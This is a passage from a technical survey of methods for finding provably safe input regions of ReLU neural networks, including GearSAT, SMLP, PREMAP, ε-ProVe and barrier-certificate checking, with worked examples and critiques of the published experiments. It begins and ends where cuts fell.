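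The 95% confidence level also applies to each region separately. If 3% of every receiver region were bad, about 76 of the 1,600 regions would still pass by chance. To claim with 95% confidence that all the passing regions meet the limit, the engineer would have to raise it from 3% to about 10%. Either claim covers only the devices and conditions that the laboratory tested.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) uses sampling instead of a proof about the network. It estimates the outputs with statistical tolerance limits, so its guarantee is also probabilistic. The Intel team needed samples because it had no formula for the device, but it had a formula for the network and could prove its claims about the network outright.

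### Retraining on the new samples

A failed region is still useful, because its measurements show where the network is wrong. The engineers can add them to the training data, retrain the network and search again. According to Brauße and colleagues' 2024 SMLP manual, they can also give these samples more weight in training, so that the old samples don't outweigh a few hundred new ones.

This reverses the usual order of refinement. In Pulina and Tacchella's method, a false counterexample showed that the approximation was too coarse. Here refinement starts from a successful proof. The solver finds a region where the network is safe, and laboratory tests check whether the device behaves as predicted there. Brauße and colleagues present this as a new way to refine a model. They applied it to the h1 pair but don't report how many regions passed the laboratory check after retraining, so the experiment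 doesn't show how quickly the network's predictions come to match the device.

Retraining changes the function, so the old proofs no longer apply. The search has to start again without its lemmas, because a point where the old network's output was too low may be fine for the new one. For the h1 receiver, each round could take another day of computing. In 2022, Brauße and colleagues acknowledged that using an SMT solver to find candidates and counterexamples can take a lot of computation, and they used a faster method for part of that work.

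The new samples also correct mainly predictions that are too high, because they come from regions where the network predicts a high output. If the network predicts a low output where the device works well, the search never proposes that region and the laboratory never measures it. Finding such regions requires sampling outside the regions the solver has proved safe.

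## Raising the threshold as far as it will go, 2021 to 2026

The searches on the Intel data worked down a fixed list of thresholds, 0.05 apart, and stopped at the first one that some region could meet. *Bayesian Optimisation with Formal Guarantees* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2021) extended GearSAT to look for the highest threshold that any region can meet. It also added a statistical optimiser that estimates where the good regions are, which reduces the number of solver calls. Brauße and colleagues published a revised version in 2022, and the software is part of SMLP.

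### The highest output that a region can guarantee

The output that a centre c can guarantee is the minimum of f over the region around c. The goal is to choose c so that this minimum is as high as possible:

y* = max over c of ( min of f(q) over all q with |q − c| ≤ r )

This is a max-min problem. In the six-neuron example with r = 1, the best centre is 7, so y* = 2, which is below the ordinary maximum of 3.

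The best centre depends on the radius:

| Radius r | Best guarantee on the narrow peak | Best guarantee on the wide hill | y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The peak has slopes of 3 and −3, so its guarantee falls three times as fast as the radius grows. The hill's guarantee stays at 2 until the region is wider than the plateau. A designer should therefore choose the peak if the settings drift by less than a third, and the hill if they drift more. Brauße and colleagues point out that shrinking the regions brings the result arbitrarily close to the ordinary maximum.

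Both versions give the same max-min formula, and the 2022 text matches it. The 2021 text describes a different problem, which is to find a maximum around which the output stays within a small distance ε of its value at the centre. In the example with r = 2, the best centre under the formula is still 7, but the output is 2 there and only 1 at the edges of the region, so 7 would fail the 2021 description for any ε below 1.

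### Binary search on the threshold

GearSATδ, the version of GearSAT with a tolerance δ, decides whether a region can meet a given threshold T. If it returns a centre, y* is at least T, and if it returns δ-unsat, the program treats T as an upper bound on y*. The program can therefore run a binary search on T, as Carlini and colleagues did on the radius, until the gap between the bounds is smaller than a chosen accuracy ε.

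If the designer doesn't know any bounds, the program first finds some by taking increasingly large steps. Starting from guesses of 0 and 1, it tries thresholds of 1, 2, 4 and so on until one fails. If the first threshold fails, it steps downward in the same way.

Here is a possible search in the example with r = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, starting from bounds of 0 and 3.

| Threshold T | Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
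|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | centre found | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2.25 | δ-unsat | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1.875 | centre found | 1.875 | 2.25 |
| 2.0625 | δ-unsat | 1.875 | 2.0625 |
| 1.96875 | δ-unsat | 1.875 | 1.96875 |
| 1.921875 | δ-unsat | 1.875 | 1.921875 |

Each search halves the gap, so six searches reduce it from 3 to less than 0.05. For an output between 0 and 1, five are enough. Greater accuracy takes only a few more searches, but these tend to be hard, because few centres are usable when the threshold is just below y*, and many that almost qualify must be ruled out when it is just above.

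The final bounds in the table put y* between 1.875 and about 1.92, but y* is 2. The error comes from reading δ-unsat as ruling out regions of radius r. The regions that reach 1.96875 or 1.921875 have a radius of 1, and none has a radius of 1.1. In such cases GearSATδ may correctly return either a centre or δ-unsat.

### How far δ can lower the upper bound

The possible error depends on how steep the function is. Suppose that f changes by at most K per unit of distance, so that

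|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K‖a − b‖

for any two points a and b. Suppose also that GearSATδ has answered δ-unsat for the threshold T. The following argument then gives a correct upper bound:

1. Take any permitted centre c. The answer δ-unsat means that the region of radius r + δ around c contains a point d with f(d) < T.
2. The smaller region of radius r contains a point d′ within δ of d.
3. The output can rise by at most Kδ between d and d′, so f(d′) < T + Kδ.
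4. The guarantee at c is therefore below T + Kδ. Since c was arbitrary, y* < T + Kδ.

The upper bound from the search can be too low by as much as Kδ. In the example, the steepest slope K is 3, so the corrected bound is 1.921875 + 0.3, or about 2.22, which is above the best guarantee of 2. The actual loss is smaller than 0.3. The sides of the wide hill have slopes of only 1 and −1, so enlarging the radius from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best guarantee from 2 to 1.9.

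The loss can be slightly larger when radii are proportional to the setting, as in most of the Intel problems. GearSATδ then excludes every centre within δ of one whose region contains the counterexample. With a 10% radius, the region containing the counterexample may have a radius up to 0.1δ larger than the excluded centre's region, so the correction is 1.1Kδ.

Both papers state the result of the binary search as T ≤ y* < T + ε, without the extra term Kδ. The 2022 theorem calls the method "δ-complete", which implies some tolerance, but doesn't give the resulting loss of output. The lower bound needs no correction, because GearSATδ checks each region at the full radius. An engineer who only needs a guaranteed score can therefore ignore Kδ, but it matters when deciding whether to look for a better design.

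Choosing δ no larger than ε/K keeps the correction below ε, but can require many more candidates. For K = 3 and ε = 0.05, δ would have to be 1/60 instead of 0.1. The worst-case number of candidates would then rise from 101 to 601 for one knob with a range of 10, and roughly 7,500-fold for five such knobs. The designer also has to know K. Adding the absolute values of the output weights in the example gives 15, which is a valid limit on K but five times too large. It is simpler to report the upper bound for radius r + δ, where it is correct even if K is unknown.

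### A statistical optimiser

Each threshold needs its own GearSATδ search, which can take thousands of solver calls, partly because nothing steers the solver toward the middle of a plateau.

Bayesian optimisation, which Jonas Mockus described in 1975, is a more careful way to choose points. Engineers often use it when each evaluation of a function takes a lot of time or computing power, as when it requires training a neural network. The function is usually modelled with a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for every untested input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is small near tested inputs and larger elsewhere.

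A formula called the acquisition function uses these predictions to choose the next input. A common one picks the input with the greatest expected improvement over the best value so far, which favours inputs where the prediction is high or very uncertain. The program evaluates the function at the chosen input, updates the model and repeats for a fixed number of steps.

The method often comes close to the maximum within a few steps, but it doesn't guarantee how close. It also ignores stability and would probably settle near x = 2 in the example. It is usually used when a function is slow to evaluate, but a small network takes almost no time to evaluate. The slow step here is the solver call, and a good guess can make one unnecessary.

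### GearOPT-BO: guesses backed by proofs

GearOPT-BO, the combined algorithm, can run the network once to confirm a centre or counterexample suggested by the optimiser. It needs a solver only to prove that no such point exists.

For each threshold, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. An optimiser that maximises suggests a centre. If the region around it contains a known counterexample, the program rejects the centre and gives the optimiser the lowest output among those counterexamples as the centre's value. Otherwise it runs the network and accepts the centre as a candidate if the output is at least T. After a fixed number of failed suggestions, the SMT solver searches instead. If the solver proves that no candidate is left, T becomes the upper bound.
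2. A second optimiser, which minimises, looks for an output below T inside the candidate's region. If it finds none, the solver carries out the region check. If the region is safe, T becomes the lower bound.
3. If either of them finds a counterexample, the program adds a lemma, as in GearSATδ, and returns to step 1.

In the example with T = 1.5 and r = 1, the first optimiser might pick 2 as a centre, where the output is 3. The second finds a counterexample at 3, where the output is 0, and the program records 0 as the centre's value. If the first optimiser next picks 2.4, the region around it also contains 3, so it gets the value 0 without a solver call. After a second counterexample, at 1, every centre from 0 to 4 gets the value 0.

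The first optimiser then moves to the wide hill and suggests, say, 7.2. The output in that region never falls below 1.8, so the second optimiser finds no counterexample, and the solver proves that none exists. The first optimiser began by modelling the output at each centre. Because of the penalties, it now models something closer to the worst output around each centre, which is what the designer wants to maximise.

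The program also passes the centres found by the solver and all known counterexamples to the first optimiser, and keeps these points when the threshold changes. If T falls from 2.25 to 1.875, a stored point with an output of 2 no longer counts as a counterexample, but one with an output of 0 still does. In the printed algorithm, the solver starts with no lemmas at each threshold, although the stored points would justify some immediately.

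Bad guesses can waste time, but they can't cause an unsafe region to be accepted, because a solver proves every accepted region safe. The guesses must still be evaluated accurately, because if rounding made an output appear lower than T when it was not, the resulting lemma could exclude a good centre.

Besides the misplaced lemmas described earlier, two slips in the 2022 pseudocode matter to anyone who implements it. One is that the algorithm ends by returning every accepted centre whose own output is at least the final lower bound. In the example, suppose it accepts 6.6 for T = 1.5 and later accepts 7 for T = 1.875. Since f(6.6) = 2, it returns both centres with a guarantee of 1.875, but the region around 6.6 includes 5.6, where the output is only 1.6. Storing the threshold proved for each centre, instead of the centre's output, fixes this.

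The other slip is in the pseudocode, which penalises only centres within r of a counterexample, while the text correctly uses r + δ. With r alone, the optimiser could generate centres ever closer together, and the proof that the search ends would no longer hold.

### Six problems from Intel

Brauße and colleagues tested the method on six networks from Intel's Electrical Validation Lab, which again predicted the signal quality of transmitters and receivers. They used radii proportional to the settings, an accuracy of ε = 0.05, the solver Z3, and an optimiser from scikit-optimize, a Python library. To see which guesses helped, they ran every problem four ways, with and without the optimiser for each kind of query. They list unfinished runs as taking more than two days.

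The table below shows the highest threshold for which each run proved a region safe. Times appear only for the runs that finished.

| Problem | Z3 alone | Optimiser for counterexamples | Optimiser for candidates | Optimiser for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.80 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 in 8,353 s |
| 2 | 0.95 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | none | 0.95 | 1.00 in 399 s | 1.00 in 514 s |
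| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | none | none | 1.00 in 1,195 s | 1.00 in 1,107 s |

The papers list a bound of 0.50 where this table has "none". Those runs had not proved any region safe, so 0.50 was probably just the starting value.

These results are good, but less uniform than the papers' summary of them. Z3 alone timed out on all six problems, where Brauße and colleagues write that it did so in many cases. On problems 0 and 4 the combination reached only 0.95 in two days, although they write that it found the best bound of 1 throughout. They also attribute the best times to using the optimiser for both queries, but problem 3 was faster with candidates only. Optimisers of this kind involve chance, and the papers report one run per setting, so a difference as small as 399 against 514 seconds may mean little.

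Almost all of the improvement came from better candidates. Using the optimiser only for counterexamples raised the bound on problem 3, lowered it on problems 1 and 2, and left the others unchanged. In that setting, Z3 proposed 14,725 candidates on problem 5, and none had a safe region. When the optimiser also proposed candidates, 4 of 33 had one.

The papers' conclusions put more emphasis on counterexamples, which the optimiser did find quickly. On average, Z3 alone took between 9 and 97 seconds to find one, depending on the problem, while the optimiser took between 0.07 and 2.3 seconds on candidates chosen by Z3. But Z3 also took only 3 to 6 seconds on candidates chosen by the optimiser, possibly because it had fewer lemmas to handle. Those runs collected at most 136 counterexamples, compared with more than 1,000 in every run by Z3 alone.

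Brauße and colleagues report another sign that the optimiser's candidates were better. Refuting a Z3 candidate took fewer than three suggestions on average, while refuting one of the optimiser's took about 8.8. The comparison is not quite fair, because the count includes suggestions made in regions that turned out to be safe, which were common among the optimiser's candidates and rare among Z3's.

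### What a failed guess means

The optimiser was much more reliable at searching for counterexamples than at searching for candidates. In 23 cases it found no counterexample in a region, and each time Z3 proved that none existed. In 72 cases it gave up looking for a candidate, and each time Z3 found one. A designer who relied on the optimiser alone would have concluded 72 times that a threshold was out of reach when some centre still met it. Z3 had not yet checked the regions around those centres, so many of those candidates may have failed later.

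Failed searches for candidates also took most of the time in some runs. When the optimiser was used only to find candidates on problem 0, 19 failed searches took 29 hours. Z3 then found all 19 candidates in less than eight minutes. Switching to Z3 sooner would probably have saved time.

The delay comes from the Gaussian process, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of points, so twice as many points take about eight times as long. Brauße and colleagues describe this cost as negligible while the optimiser has found fewer than 50 candidates, but it had found only 13 in the run with the 29 hours of failed searches. The number of candidates suggested is a better guide than the number found. The runs that finished used 96 to 525 suggestions, and those that timed out used 1,098 to 1,247, although a run that lasts two days would collect more anyway.

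Brauße and colleagues suggest restarting the optimiser from time to time, the way solvers for logical formulas restart their searches. Their first trials indicated that the optimiser would have to choose carefully which points to keep after a restart.

The solver's checks remained necessary even where the optimiser did well. On problem 3, Brauße and colleagues examined centres that the optimiser had proposed without proof. Around some of the early ones, which were narrow peaks like the one at x = 2, the output at nearby points differed by much more than the accuracy of 0.05.

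### Bounds from below only

The experiments hardly test the half of the binary search that finds upper bounds. An upper bound comes from Z3 proving that no candidate is left, and the 2021 table lists zero such proofs for all 24 runs. Neither version explains how the threshold was shown to be as high as possible in the five runs that finished. The program may have treated 1 as the known maximum, but three other runs also reached 1.00 and still timed out.

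A guarantee of 1 also calls for caution. If the scale is the same as in 2020, the network predicts a perfect signal everywhere in the region. A ReLU network can output values above 1. Many of the 2020 regions failed in the laboratory at lower thresholds, and the 2022 paper reports no measurements on real devices.

It is also unclear why Z3 alone did so badly. Two years earlier, the same kind of search had collected up to 100 regions per case within hours on data from the same laboratory. The 2020 program required a margin at the centre, which may have improved its candidates, and the newer networks may have been larger. The papers don't give the networks' sizes or how many inputs they had.

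### SMLP

SMLP, the Symbolic Machine Learning Prover, combines these algorithms with training and retraining the model. It is free software under the Apache 2.0 licence.

SMLP's central formula replaces f(q, x) ≥ T in the GEAR formula with a condition C on the model's outputs. C can be any quantifier-free condition, such as signal quality of at least 0.9 and power consumption below some limit. When SMLP maximises an output, it raises T and leaves the other parts of C unchanged.

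The manual by Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024) describes six ways of exploring a trained model:

- **Certify** takes complete values for the knobs and free inputs and checks that they satisfy a condition stably.
- **Query** searches for such values.
- **Verify** takes knob settings and checks a property for all permitted free inputs.
- **Synthesize** searches for knob settings that work for all permitted free inputs.
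- **Optimize** looks for the settings with the best guaranteed output.
- **Optimized synthesis** does the same while also enforcing the designer's other requirements.

The solver may choose any values for the free inputs that satisfy the query, so a solution shows what is possible under the model but is not necessarily a usable design.

With several objectives, such as high speed and low power, there may be no single best design, so SMLP looks for a Pareto optimum, a design in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. It scales each objective to run from 0 to 1, so an accuracy of 0.05 means 5% of the objective's range. The user sets ε and δ separately. Scaling also changes K, so a designer who wants to correct the upper bound has to calculate K for the scaled objective.

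SMLP uses existing solvers for the individual queries. Brauße and colleagues tried general solvers such as Z3, as well as ksmt, which some of them helped to develop for nonlinear constraints. It therefore suits models that linear arithmetic cannot express. Exact arithmetic is slow, but typical problems have only 5 to 20 variables, which helps keep running times manageable.

In 2024, Brauße and colleagues were still working on support for dedicated neural network verifiers and for ONNX, a common file format for trained networks. Such verifiers are well suited to checking a candidate's region. They are less suited to finding the next candidate, because that query includes all the lemmas, each with its own "or", and some knobs may take only whole numbers or named options. A combined program could send the region checks to a dedicated verifier and still use a general solver to find candidates.

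## Mapping the whole safe set, 2023 to 2026

GearSAT and SMLP return boxes whose radius the designer has to choose in advance. A different radius needs a new search, and the boxes can leave out much of the safe set. Several methods published since 2023 try to describe the whole safe set instead. The safe set is a preimage, meaning the set of all inputs for which a function's output lies in a given set, here the outputs of at least T.

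For the six-neuron example with T = 1, the preimage consists of [4/3, 8/3] and [5, 9]. The intervals have lengths 4/3 and 4, so together they cover 53% of the domain from 0 to 10.

An exact map exists for every ReLU network, but it can require exponentially many linear pieces. Matoba and Fleuret's exact method from 2020 took about 53 minutes for a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons. Most newer methods produce an incomplete map, using linear bounds or random samples instead of an SMT solver.

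### Filling the safe set from the inside

An inner approximation contains only safe inputs but may miss some of them. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) introduced a way to build one without an SMT solver, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) improved the method in *PREMAP*.

PREMAP computes a linear lower bound on the network's output over a box of inputs, as fast verifiers also do. Wherever this bound is at least T, the output must be too. The inputs where the bound is at least T form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, because a linear bound divides the box with a straight cut.

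One bound for a large box is usually too loose to be useful, so PREMAP repeats three steps:

1. It draws random points in each box and estimates how much of the safe set there its polytopes still miss.
2. It cuts the box with the largest missing volume in two.
3. It calculates new bounds for both parts. These are usually tighter, because a smaller box leaves fewer neurons unfixed.

The program stops when the estimated coverage, the share of the safe set that lies inside the polytopes, reaches a target. The user can also interrupt it at any time and keep the polytopes found so far.

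In the example, the bound for [7.5, 10] is the line 8 − 0.8x, which falls from 2 to 0. The bound is at least 1 up to x = 8.75, so PREMAP can accept [7.5, 8.75]. PREMAP misses the part from 8.75 to 9, where the network's output is still at least 1. The table shows what happens if the program always halves the interval with the largest missing part.

| Interval cut | Cut at | Proved safe so far | Share of the safe set |
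|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5 | only the point 5 | 0% |
| 5 to 10 | 7.5 | [5, 8.75] | 70% |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | [2.22, 2.67], [5, 8.75] | 79% |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.25 | [1.67, 2.67], [5, 8.75] | 89% |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | 1.875 | [1.33, 2.67], [5, 8.75] | 95% |
| 7.5 to 10 | 8.75 | [1.33, 2.67], [5, 9] | 100% |

Six cuts are enough to find the whole safe set here, although the first gains nothing. Cuts that gain nothing are a problem when there are several inputs, because the program must also choose which input's range to halve. If every possible cut yields an empty polytope, the polytopes give no basis for that choice. Zhang and colleagues score each cut by how close the sampled points come to passing the test, which also favors cuts that will help later. On three control networks, this score roughly halved the average running time.

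For images, PREMAP splits on neurons instead, as Split-and-Conquer does, and picks the neuron that divides the box most evenly. If it continues until every neuron is fixed, the map becomes exact, though this can again take exponentially many splits.

PREMAP proves that each polytope is safe, apart from possible rounding errors, but it estimates coverage from random points. Zhang and colleagues also use the polytopes to prove statements such as "at least 90% of this region is safe". Their printed algorithm compares an estimated volume with the 90% threshold, so it needs exact volumes to give a proof. Exact volumes take a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

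### Closing in from the outside

An outer approximation contains the whole safe set but may include unsafe inputs. PREMAP builds one from linear upper bounds on the network's output. If the upper bound at a point is below T, the point can't be safe, so PREMAP discards it.

An outer approximation can prove that no safe region of a given size exists, although the designer can't choose a setting from it. Suppose the designer of the six-neuron system wants a region of radius 2.5, which is 5 wide. Cutting the domain at 2.5, 3.75 and 5 and calculating an upper bound for each of the four pieces leaves only [0.56, 2.92] and [5, 9]. Both intervals are narrower than 5, so no such region exists. GearSAT would have to prove this by ruling out centres.

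Kotha and colleagues (2023) developed a different outer method, INVPROP. It assumes the output meets the requirement and works backward to tighten the bounds on neurons in earlier layers, much as Reluplex did when it used the required output to fix a neuron. It uses linear bounds instead of an SMT solver. Users can turn it into an inner method by enclosing the unsafe set and keeping everything outside the enclosure.

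Zhang and colleagues, who developed PREMAP, compared it with INVPROP. On the small network with two inputs, INVPROP gave a slightly tighter outer approximation and took 0.8 seconds, compared with 1.1 for PREMAP. But INVPROP has to pass bounds back to the input again for each layer it tightens, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers. On a larger network that steers an aircraft in formation, INVPROP's inner approximation covered 44% of the safe set after six minutes, while PREMAP's covered 77% after 13 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

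### What PREMAP can map

The next table lists inner approximations from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. For the three controllers, it shows the largest input region they tested.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 4 | 95% | 1.1 |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4, one held fixed | 21 | 15 | 91% | 11 |
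| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 66 | 76% | 31 |
| Landing on the moon | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75% | 76 |
| Flying in formation | 8 | 512 | 677 | 75% | 590 |
| Reading a digit, each pixel ±0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 75% | 366 |

The program stopped at a target coverage of 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others, so these figures don't show the highest it could reach. Near full coverage, the number of polytopes rises steeply for the larger networks. The exact method needed 131 polytopes and 106 minutes for the collision avoidance networks and could not handle the controllers.

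The last row's result, though surprisingly good for a problem with 784 inputs, covers only small changes to a single image. Zhang and colleagues also tested PREMAP by letting the pixels in a small patch take any brightness. It covered a 3 × 3 patch in the centre completely with one polytope. For a 4 × 4 patch there, it produced 678 polytopes in nearly nine minutes and covered only 43%. In a corner of the image, it covered 86% for a 7 × 7 patch with just seven polytopes. The number of inputs therefore matters less than the number of neurons they leave unfixed, and central pixels probably affect more neurons.

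Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. For one digit with changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, α,β-CROWN returned no result within its time limit, while PREMAP reported 100% coverage after three seconds. PREMAP estimates coverage from samples, which could miss a small gap containing a counterexample, so the 100% figure does not prove that the whole region is safe. The result is more useful as a map of where the network certainly classifies the digit correctly.

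### Counting is harder than checking

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) studied the problem of counting the counterexamples in a region, which they named #DNN-Verification. Counting requires a finite number of inputs, so they round inputs to machine precision. For real-valued inputs, the corresponding quantity is the volume of the unsafe set.

The exact algorithm can use any complete verifier, including an SMT solver. It uses the verifier to check whether a box contains a counterexample and whether it contains a safe point. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the algorithm adds its volume to the safe or unsafe total. The resulting list of safe boxes also serves as a map of the safe set.

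Their later paper *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* recounts that the counting problem is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. The proof uses the counting version of 3-SAT. In the network built earlier from a list of clauses, each assignment that satisfies all the clauses corresponds to one input, so counting those inputs would count the assignments. Producing the whole map is at least as hard, because the count is easy to get from the map.

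No deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can always even approximate the number of solutions to within a constant factor unless P = NP. Such an estimate would be 0 only when there are no solutions, so it would also determine whether a solution exists.

### Accepting boxes after 3,500 samples

In the same paper, Marzari and colleagues replaced the verifier with random sampling, so their algorithm, ε-ProVe, never calls an SMT solver or calculates a linear bound. It runs the network on n random points in a box. If all of them are safe, it adds the box to its safe list, and if all are unsafe, to its unsafe list. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box and tests the pieces the same way, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

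The guarantee follows the same arithmetic as the laboratory samples on the Intel devices. If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box is unsafe, the chance that all n samples miss the unsafe part is less than R^n. To have confidence α in all m boxes on the list at once, the user needs

n ≥ log(1 − α^(1/m)) / log R

For α = 99.9%, R = 99.5% and 10,000 boxes, this gives about 3,200 samples per box, and the experiments used 3,500. At most 0.5% of each listed box is then unsafe, with 99.9% confidence.

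Marzari and colleagues compared the share of inputs that ε-ProVe found safe with an exact count for small networks, and with an estimate from a million random points for larger ones.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes | Safe share found | Comparison value | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 61 |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 53.0% | 55.9% | 76 |
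| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 27 |

The exact count for the first network, which has only 64 hidden neurons, took almost four hours. Across all the networks tested, ε-ProVe found a safe share on average 1.3% below the comparison value.

The paper also promises that the list covers a large part of the safe set. If the safe set consists of boxes whose sides are at least k times the minimum length ε, the list covers at least

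((k − 2)/k)^d

of it, where d is the number of inputs and every range is scaled to length 1. This promise requires ε^d to be larger than 1 − R. With five inputs and R = 99.5%, the sides of even the smallest boxes would have to be longer than about 0.35. At most two such lengths fit into a range of 1, so k is at most 2 and the formula guarantees a coverage of zero. The good coverage for ACAS Xu is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not explain. The limit of 0.5% on the unsafe part of each box doesn't depend on this condition.

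An exact tool then checked all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had listed for one of the small networks and found no unsafe points in 250 of them. The other two were 0.03% and 0.05% unsafe, which is well within the guarantee, but a region check would have rejected both. A designer who needs a proof can use ε-ProVe to find candidate boxes quickly, then check the chosen one with a solver.

Later work also uses such lists to improve the network. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds an approximate enumeration of unsafe regions into the training of networks that certify a control system's safety. Ordinary training adds individual counterexamples, often found by gradient search. Enumeration can supply whole regions where the certificate fails, including ones that a gradient search might miss.

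### Exact reasoning where the output crosses the threshold

Some requirements are not linear. A car's braking distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Mosaic, an algorithm by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), checks requirements containing polynomials for ReLU networks. It replaces these requirements with linear approximations that an existing verifier can handle, then uses exact reasoning to check the regions where the verifier finds possible counterexamples. This removes false alarms, so the method is complete. Mosaic can also list all the regions that contain counterexamples, instead of stopping at the first one. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer listed these regions for an aircraft collision avoidance network in scenarios where the network was unsafe.

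*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses SMT solvers more directly. A barrier certificate is a function that is at least 0 on exactly those states that form a set a moving system can never leave once inside. This is a safe set with T = 0. To show that the system stays inside, it is enough to check the boundary, where the output is exactly 0.

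Their algorithm maps this boundary piece by piece:

1. It picks one point with an output above 0 and one below, and repeatedly halves the line between them until the two points are very close together.
2. It finds a linear piece of the network there that the boundary crosses.
3. It uses linear programs to find the sides of this piece that the boundary also crosses, and moves through them to the neighbouring pieces.
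4. It repeats step 3 for every new piece until no more appear.

The algorithm finds every boundary piece only if the boundary is connected. In the six-neuron example, the boundary for T = 1 consists of four separate points: 4/3, 8/3, 5 and 9. Starting at 5, the algorithm would find the piece from 4 to 6 and stop. This matters little for a barrier certificate, which needs only one connected part that meets all the conditions. A designer looking for every safe region would need to run the algorithm again from other points, and might still miss one.

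On each piece, the output has the form w·x + b. If v(x) is the system's velocity at state x, the output changes at the rate w·v(x). The system cannot leave the set if this rate is at least 0 everywhere on the boundary. Ren and colleagues check this condition in two ways.

An SMT solver can search the piece's boundary for a point where the rate is negative. If it returns "unsat", no such point exists and the piece passes. For systems described by polynomials, Z3 can in principle always decide whether such a point exists. For other nonlinear systems, the team suggests dReal, a solver with a numerical tolerance. An "unsat" from dReal is a proof, but if dReal reports a possible point instead, that result may only reflect the tolerance.

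Alternatively, an optimiser can minimise the rate on each piece. For linear systems, this is a linear program and gives a definite answer. For nonlinear systems, the optimiser can disprove the certificate by finding a negative value, but it can't prove the certificate, because it may miss a lower value elsewhere. The team therefore ran the optimiser first on these systems and used dReal only if the optimiser found no violations. GearOPT-BO divides the work similarly.

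This combination settled all 24 test cases, while an earlier method from 2023 verified only five. The main results give one total time per case, so they show how quickly the time rises with the number of inputs, but not whether the optimiser or the solver was faster. The times below are presumably in seconds.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | 192 | 774 |
| 3 | 192 | 19,686 |
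| 4 | 48 | 9,993 |
| 6 | 20 | 19,842 |
| 6 | 24 | 31,113 |

A network with six inputs and 20 neurons took as long to map as one with three inputs and 192 neurons. Most Intel problems had six inputs or more, so mapping their boundaries exactly would probably be slow even though the networks had only 21 neurons.

### When a map is worth having

A map is most useful when requirements are still changing. A designer can use it to see what they would give up for a larger radius, or to pick the cheapest setting from several safe areas. It also helps them choose between two networks that both fail a region check, since one may be unsafe only in a tiny corner of the domain and the other in half of it.

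But a map does not directly give a box with room around its centre. After the six cuts in the example, the wide hill consists of the adjoining intervals [5, 7.5], [7.5, 8.75] and [8.75, 9]. The widest has room for a radius of 1.25, while together they have room for 2. Joining them is easy with one input but hard with eight inputs and hundreds of polytopes. A program could run GearSAT on the map instead of the network, using the solver to search for a point that is in the candidate's box but outside every polytope. This query contains no neurons, although each polytope adds an "or". A point in a gap between polytopes might still be safe, so a failure would not prove that the network has no safe region.

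Coverage is a poor guide to the available radius. With eight inputs, a box whose sides are 3.5% shorter has only 75% of the original volume, so a map with 75% coverage may lose almost none of the radius. Even 1% of the volume is enough for a box 56% as wide. But a thin gap through the middle of the safe set can halve the radius of the largest box while hardly changing the coverage.

Mapping the safe set isn't enough when some inputs are free, meaning the designer can't control them. On a map of wire thickness against temperature, for example, the designer still has to find a thickness that is safe at every permitted temperature, even if the thickness varies slightly. A large safe area may contain no such thickness. GearSAT includes this condition in its search.

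An engineer who needs one setting and already knows how far it can drift needs only a single box. A fixed-radius search can stop at the first box it finds, even if it has explored only a small part of the domain. It loses much of this advantage if it has to prove that no such box exists, because its lemmas must rule out every centre where the output is high enough.

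## Checking larger networks, 2020 to 2026: what scales and what fails

A region search spends much of its time on region checks, so a faster check speeds up the whole search. The fastest verifiers now replace each ReLU with straight lines, which is quick but approximate, and split the problem only where the approximation is too coarse. They can check some image networks with more than 100 million weights, but they fail on others with fewer than 100,000.

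### Replacing a ReLU with a triangle

Suppose a neuron's sum z ranges from a to b over the region, where a is negative and b is positive. A graph of its output h = max(0, z) runs flat from (a, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (b, b). The smallest convex shape that contains this bent line is the triangle with corners at those three points. Its sides are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

This is the linear relaxation of the ReLU. The verifier lets h take any value in the triangle, which contains every value the neuron can produce and some that it can't. A proof found this way is therefore valid, but a counterexample may be false.

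In the six-neuron example, two neurons are unfixed on [5, 9]. The one that switches on at 6 has a sum from −1 to 3, so its output is at most 3(x − 5)/4. The one that switches on at 8 has a sum from −3 to 1, so its output is at most (x − 5)/4. The other four neurons add up to x − 4, which gives

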